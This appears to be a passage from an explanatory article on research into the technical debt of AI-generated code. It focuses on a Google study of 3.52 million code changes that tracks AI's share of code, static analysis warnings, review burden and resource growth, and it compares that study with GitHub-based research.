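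Another weakness of these comparisons is that people and agents do different jobs. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026) plan to address this in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, a registered report, which means they published their method before collecting results. They intend to take requests that programmers dealt with before 2021, restore each project to its state at the time and have agents do the same work. Their source contains about 628,000 such requests from 450 established projects, though they may use only a sample.

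To estimate debt over time, the researchers will add up the differences between the agents' solutions and the human ones from one release to the next. If an agent's solutions to four requests each leave three more warnings than the human ones, the simulated release will have 12 more. The researchers acknowledge that this assumes the differences don't affect one another. In a real project, the agent's second change would build on its first, and an awkward early design could make every later change worse. The agents may also have an unfair advantage, because the human solutions have been public for years and could be in the models' training data.

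## Google's study of 3.52 million code changes

Google's programming tools record where code comes from as people write it, so researchers there don't have to search for comments or signatures. On 6 August 2026, Tran and colleagues posted a study based on these logs. It covers 3.52 million changes that programmers submitted between 1 April 2025 and 1 April 2026, and the most detailed analysis is of 10.46 million lines of C++. The paper doesn't name the company, but its authors list Google as their affiliation.

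A change is a set of edits that a programmer submits together, much like a pull request. Google keeps its code in one large shared repository with a central review system. The researchers left out machine-generated files and code from outside suppliers, which had badly distorted the GitHub comparison of how long a line of code survives.

### From bytes to an AI share

The logs label each changed byte (one character in ordinary code) as typed by a person or produced by an AI feature. The researchers then carry these labels forward to the version the programmer submitted. They treat completions, chat answers, agents' edits and automated rewrites as a single AI category.

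Suppose a completion tool suggests `cost += price;`. The programmer accepts it, then types ` * qty` before the semicolon:

```cpp
cost += price * qty;
```

Ignoring any indentation, the line has 20 bytes, of which 14 came from the tool and 6 from the programmer. Its AI share is

14 / (14 + 6) = 70%.

If a static analysis tool then flags the line, the researchers count 0.7 of a warning against AI and 0.3 against the human. They use the whole line's share even if the warning is about `qty`, because these tools often mark only a small part of the code involved.

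To calculate a function's AI share, they add up the bytes on all its lines. If the only other line has 60 bytes and the programmer typed them all, the function's AI share is 14 / 80, or 17.5%. Averaging the two lines' shares would give 35%, which overstates the tool's part. They calculate the share for a whole change the same way.

Authoring logs are much better evidence than a comment or a classifier, but they only show who typed the code, not who thought of it. A programmer who retypes a chatbot's answer from another screen counts as the author, while one who accepts a completion of exactly what they were about to type does not.

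The researchers also leave out bytes of unknown origin. If a fifth of the code were of unknown origin and AI wrote 68.62% of the rest, AI's share of all the code could be anywhere from 55% to 75%.

Similar records may become available outside Google. Cursor's *Agent Trace* is an open format for recording which files and lines came from AI and from which model. The *Percentage of Code Written* measure from Windsurf, another maker of AI coding tools, counts new bytes that persist.

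### From 29% to 69% in a year

Across Google's major programming languages, AI's share of submitted code with a known origin rose from 28.99% in April 2025 to 68.62% in March 2026. In C++, it rose from 28.56% to 62.80%. The share levelled off in some parts of the company after early growth. By March 2026, it had reached 70.19% in machine learning and 67.45% in consumer products.

Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported that code completion already accounted for 50% of characters in June 2024. This figure isn't directly comparable with the later 29%, so the two don't show that AI use fell. Chandra and Tabachnyk divided the characters that programmers accepted from AI by the total they accepted or typed, leaving out pasted text. Their measure would still count a suggestion that somebody accepted and deleted a minute later, whereas Tran's team looked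 at what remained in the submitted code.

Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the AI-generated share of Google's new code as 25% for 2024 and 75% for April 2026. These figures are closer to the trend in the logs.

### Larger changes, slightly shorter functions

| C++ median | AI | Human | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed per change | 89 | 33 | 0.284 |
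| Files touched per change | 3 | 2 | 0.233 |
| Share of new code | 83% | 60% | 0.232 |
| Lines per function | 11 | 15 | −0.118 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per function | 3 | 3 | −0.029 |

AI-generated changes were larger and had a higher proportion of new code, while programmers working by hand more often modified existing code. The functions hardly differed, and both of their Cliff's deltas are negligible by the usual convention.

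### Header files, copying and loops

Tran and colleagues sorted static analysis warnings into five groups and compared the number per thousand lines. A ratio above 1 means that AI code had more:

| Group of warnings | Ratio, AI to human | Largest category in the group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and resource use | 1.23 | Copying and memory allocation | 1.39 |
| Maintainability and readability | 1.08 | Interface and coupling | 1.15 |
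| Modern language and library use | 1.04 | Old-fashioned language features | 0.82 |
| Correctness and safety | 0.94 | Misused functions and invalid calls | 0.93 |
| Policy and portability | 0.92 | Policy violations | 0.91 |

AI code did slightly better on correctness and safety. Where it did worse, two categories made up 82% of the excess: interface and coupling, and copying and memory allocation.

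"Interface and coupling" sounds like a problem with the design of the software, but 98.95% of these warnings came from two checks on header files. A C++ file uses headers to learn what other files provide:

```cpp
#include "order.h"
#include "tax.h"

double total(const Order& order) {
    return order.price;
}
```

The first of the two checks, LLVM's *misc-include-cleaner*, would flag `tax.h` because nothing here uses it. It also flags the opposite mistake, where a file uses something from a header that it includes only through another header. The second check flags functions or variables defined in full inside a header, which can cause clashes when several files include that header.

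An unused header doesn't change what the program does. LLVM's *Include Cleaner* explains that removing one avoids needless parsing and an unnecessary dependency. This can save a lot of build time in a repository as large as Google's, but it's mostly a matter of tidiness. Unused headers are also different from the coupling between classes that Mao and colleagues measured.

The copying warnings have more to do with speed. About half concern a missing "move", where a program copies a value it could have handed over. The extra copy takes little time or memory for a customer's name, but much more for a list of a million orders.

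It is unclear whether AI code had more warnings overall. Interface and coupling warnings made up 43.96% of the warnings in AI code and 40.36% in human code. Combined with the ratio of 1.15, those shares imply that AI code had about 6% more warnings per line in total. The same calculation for misused functions implies about 5% fewer. The researchers may have calculated the shares and ratios differently, but the overall difference is small by either estimate.

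They also counted how often the code used loops and library functions. Here are two ways to add up a list of prices:

```cpp
double total = 0;
for (double price : prices) total += price;

double total = std::accumulate(prices.begin(), prices.end(), 0.0);
```

AI code had about twice as many loops like the first and used fewer library functions like the second. How many fewer is uncertain, because the paper's table gives a ratio of about 0.4 (60% fewer), while its text gives 30–40% fewer. Loops add to cyclomatic complexity, but it was about the same in both groups, so the AI functions probably had fewer conditions of other kinds.

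Library functions aren't always faster than newly written code, and for a simple sum the two may run equally fast. The loss of speed is greater when a programmer or an AI tool rewrites something that specialists have optimised. Tran and colleagues suggest that general-purpose models know too little about Google's internal libraries to use them. Two outside software specialists give a similar explanation in LeadDev's *AI code is correct and still costs you more* (2026). One of them, Annie Vella of Westpac New Zealand, points out that people also rewrite existing code when they don't know about it, but they can ask a colleague.

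### Review, builds and reverts

| Outcome | Ratio, AI to human |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block submission | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 |
| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Build failures | About 1.3 |
| Faults found by sanitizers | About 1.3 |
| Reverts | About 0.9 |

A build failure means the automated system couldn't turn the code into a working program. A sanitizer reports faults in a running program, such as the use of memory the program has already released.

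AI-generated changes drew more feedback from reviewers and automated checks before they were merged, but people were slightly less likely to revert them afterwards. This is reassuring about the review process, though it's weaker evidence about the quality of the code as originally generated, because the extra feedback may have led people to fix more of its faults before merging.

Size could explain much of the extra reviewing. The typical AI change was 2.7 times as long as the typical human one, but it drew 1.39 times as many comments and 1.92 times as many blocking threads. Reviewers may therefore have objected to AI code less often per changed line. The paper describes a method for comparing changes of similar size, but reports these ratios unadjusted.

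Larger changes are still a burden on reviewers. In *Balancing AI tensions*, Baolin and Harvey describe 1,110 written comments from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. Engineers said that AI helped them write faster but that they spent some of the saved time checking its output. When an author used AI to produce a very large change, the reviewer still had to go through every line. Baolin and Harvey recommend splitting such work into small batches. The comments show what engineers noticed but don't measure how common each problem was, and earlier survey questions may have steered people towards code generation.

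Tran and colleagues found no clear link between the length or number of reviews and how much inefficient code remained. They had expected tired or overly trusting reviewers to let more of it through. An unnecessary copy is easy to miss in a 200-line change that otherwise works.

### Where the 5 to 8% comes from

The study's best-known result is a 5–8% increase in computing resources for functions written mostly by AI, compared with functions that people had mostly typed. The researchers followed these functions in running software and matched the two groups by how much editing the functions had received. Each group had about 6,000 functions after matching.

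The researchers measured each function's use of processor time and memory as a share of the whole application's use, then tracked the growth of that share with an index that started at 1. If a function took 1% of a program's processor time at the start of the study and 1.25% later, its index would be 1.25.

| Growth index by early 2026 | AI | Human | AI divided by human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor time | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.05 |
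| Memory | 1.36 | 1.25 | 1.09 |

With an AI index of 1.36, the memory figure is closer to 9% than 8%. But the paper gives the index as "nearly" 1.36, and 1.35 would give exactly 8%.

The 5–8% is a gap in growth between two groups of functions. It doesn't mean that AI code uses 5–8% more resources than human code doing the same job, or that Google's total computing use rose by that much. Human-written functions also grew as a share of their applications, by about a quarter.

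Different kinds of work could produce this gap. If a programmer asks an agent to make a checkout function look up delivery dates as well as prices, the function will use more processor time no matter who writes the new code. Matching changes by amount of editing only partly deals with this, because a ten-line edit could correct some wording or add a slow database search.

The researchers also examined how processor time was divided. Between the first and last months of the study, the share spent in a function's own code rose by 0.88 percentage points in the AI group and fell by 2.57 in the human group. This fits the finding that AI code does more work in its own loops. But about three quarters of the gap between the groups comes from the fall in the human group, and the researchers didn't establish what caused that fall. The share spent in shared libraries fell in both groups, by 2.34 points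 in the AI group and 1.27 in the human group.

According to Tran and colleagues, the results confirm that inefficient coding habits raise running costs. The loops, the copying and the faster growth occur together, and the explanation is plausible. But to confirm it, they would need to rewrite some of the AI functions without the extra loops and copies, run both versions on the same work and measure the difference.

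### Feedback on 50 functions

In a separate experiment, the researchers tested whether better instructions would reduce the inefficiencies. They chose 50 C++ functions that each had at least one targeted warning. They removed the code inside each function, kept a description of its inputs, outputs and purpose, and asked a coding agent to write the code again. The agent wrote each function three times under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 450 new versions before the researchers excluded any that failed their checks.

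| Version | Warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.28 | |
| Basic request | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| With general feedback | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| With feedback on the targeted warnings | 1.12 | 0.385 |

Targeted feedback cut warnings by 0.14 per function, or 11.1%. Across 50 functions, that is a drop from 63 warnings to 56.

For the efficiency score, each new version gets 1 if it is more efficient than the original, 0.5 if it is about equal and 0 if it is worse. The measure counts processor instructions twice as heavily as memory. Targeted feedback raised the average by 31%, but 0.385 is still below 0.5. If *b* is the share of versions that were better and *w* the share that were worse, then

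score = (1 + *b* − *w*) / 2.

A score of 0.385 means the share of worse versions was 23 percentage points higher than the share of better ones. The gap was 41 points with the basic request, so feedback helped, but the agent's code still tended to be less efficient than the code it replaced.

The researchers chose only functions that had at least one warning, so even an average rewrite might be expected to have fewer, but the agent's basic versions had almost as many as the originals.

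Tran and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses come largely from default settings and prompts without enough context, and that the preference for loops "vanishes" with suitable guidance. The experiment doesn't support such a strong claim. They reported warnings and efficiency but not the number of loops, and most of the targeted warnings remained. They also didn't test whether giving the agent more information about Google's libraries would help, although their favoured explanation is that it lacks this information.

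### Who used AI, and which AI

As on GitHub, nobody assigned the tasks at random. Programmers may use AI more for new features, in unfamiliar parts of the code or when they have less experience, and any of these could lead to more review comments. The researchers compared changes from the same month and part of the company where they could, but they acknowledge that their results don't prove AI caused the differences.

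Timing could also confound the comparison. AI's share more than doubled during the year, so the AI code is newer on average than the human code, with more of it from early 2026 and less from spring 2025.

The AI group also mixes several generations of models, from small ones built for fast completion to those behind later agents, and the data don't identify them. The average therefore can't show whether a problem has disappeared or is growing. Unnecessary copying may already have disappeared if an old completion model caused most of it, while a fault found only in agents' code could be growing.

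Google has a commercial interest in the subject. Its engineers use its own Gemini models, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The Next Web's *Pichai opens Cloud Next 2026 with $240B backlog* (2026) reports eight million paid seats for Google's Gemini Enterprise. Many of the study's findings are more credible because they are unflattering to AI tools. The claim that better prompts can fix the faults deserves more caution, because it suits Google's commercial interest and is based on only 50 functions. Google keeps the underlying data private, so outsiders can't check it.

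### Why AI changes are larger here and smaller on GitHub

Mao and colleagues found the opposite pattern on GitHub. In the April version of their paper, AI-associated commits changed an average of 24.70 lines, compared with 152.02 for human commits.

Part of the disagreement may come from comparing medians with averages. Take these made-up changes, listed by number of lines:

| | Sizes | Median | Average |
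|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20, 60, 89, 110, 121 | 89 | 80 |
| Human | 5, 10, 33, 60, 652 | 33 | 152 |

The median AI change is larger than the median human change, but the average AI change is smaller because one enormous human change raises the human average. The human commits in the April version had a standard deviation of 1,834 lines. However, Mao and colleagues also found a significant difference with rank-based tests, so a few giant commits are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

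The two settings also differ in the size of human changes. Choosing human-written files at random on GitHub tends to favor very large commits, and the average human commit in the April version touched 345 files. At Google, where a reviewer normally has to read a change before it is merged, the median human change touched two files.

Google's definition of an AI change probably widens its gap in the other direction. Typing a one-word correction is often quicker than asking an AI for it, so tiny changes mostly end up in the human group. A quarter of the human changes at Google had 8 lines or fewer, while a quarter of the AI changes had 27 or fewer. Accepting a large block of generated code usually produces a change that is both long and mostly AI-written.

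A comment can put a commit in the AI group even if AI wrote little of it. If someone adds a 30-line ChatGPT function as part of a 400-line commit, Mao and colleagues would classify the commit as AI-associated, while counting bytes would classify it as mostly human. This method alone would make their AI commits larger, so other differences must outweigh its effect.

The tools and dates probably explain much of the difference between the GitHub and Google results. The GitHub sample is mainly code that people credited to ChatGPT, some of it several years old, whereas Google's more recent data include agents that can edit many files at once. In line with Google's results, Kraishan's study of public pull requests found that Claude Code's were typically much larger than people's. Those pull requests were also on GitHub, so the difference between public projects and a large company can't be the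 main reason. The results seem to depend more on how much of the work people hand over and which human changes researchers compare it with.
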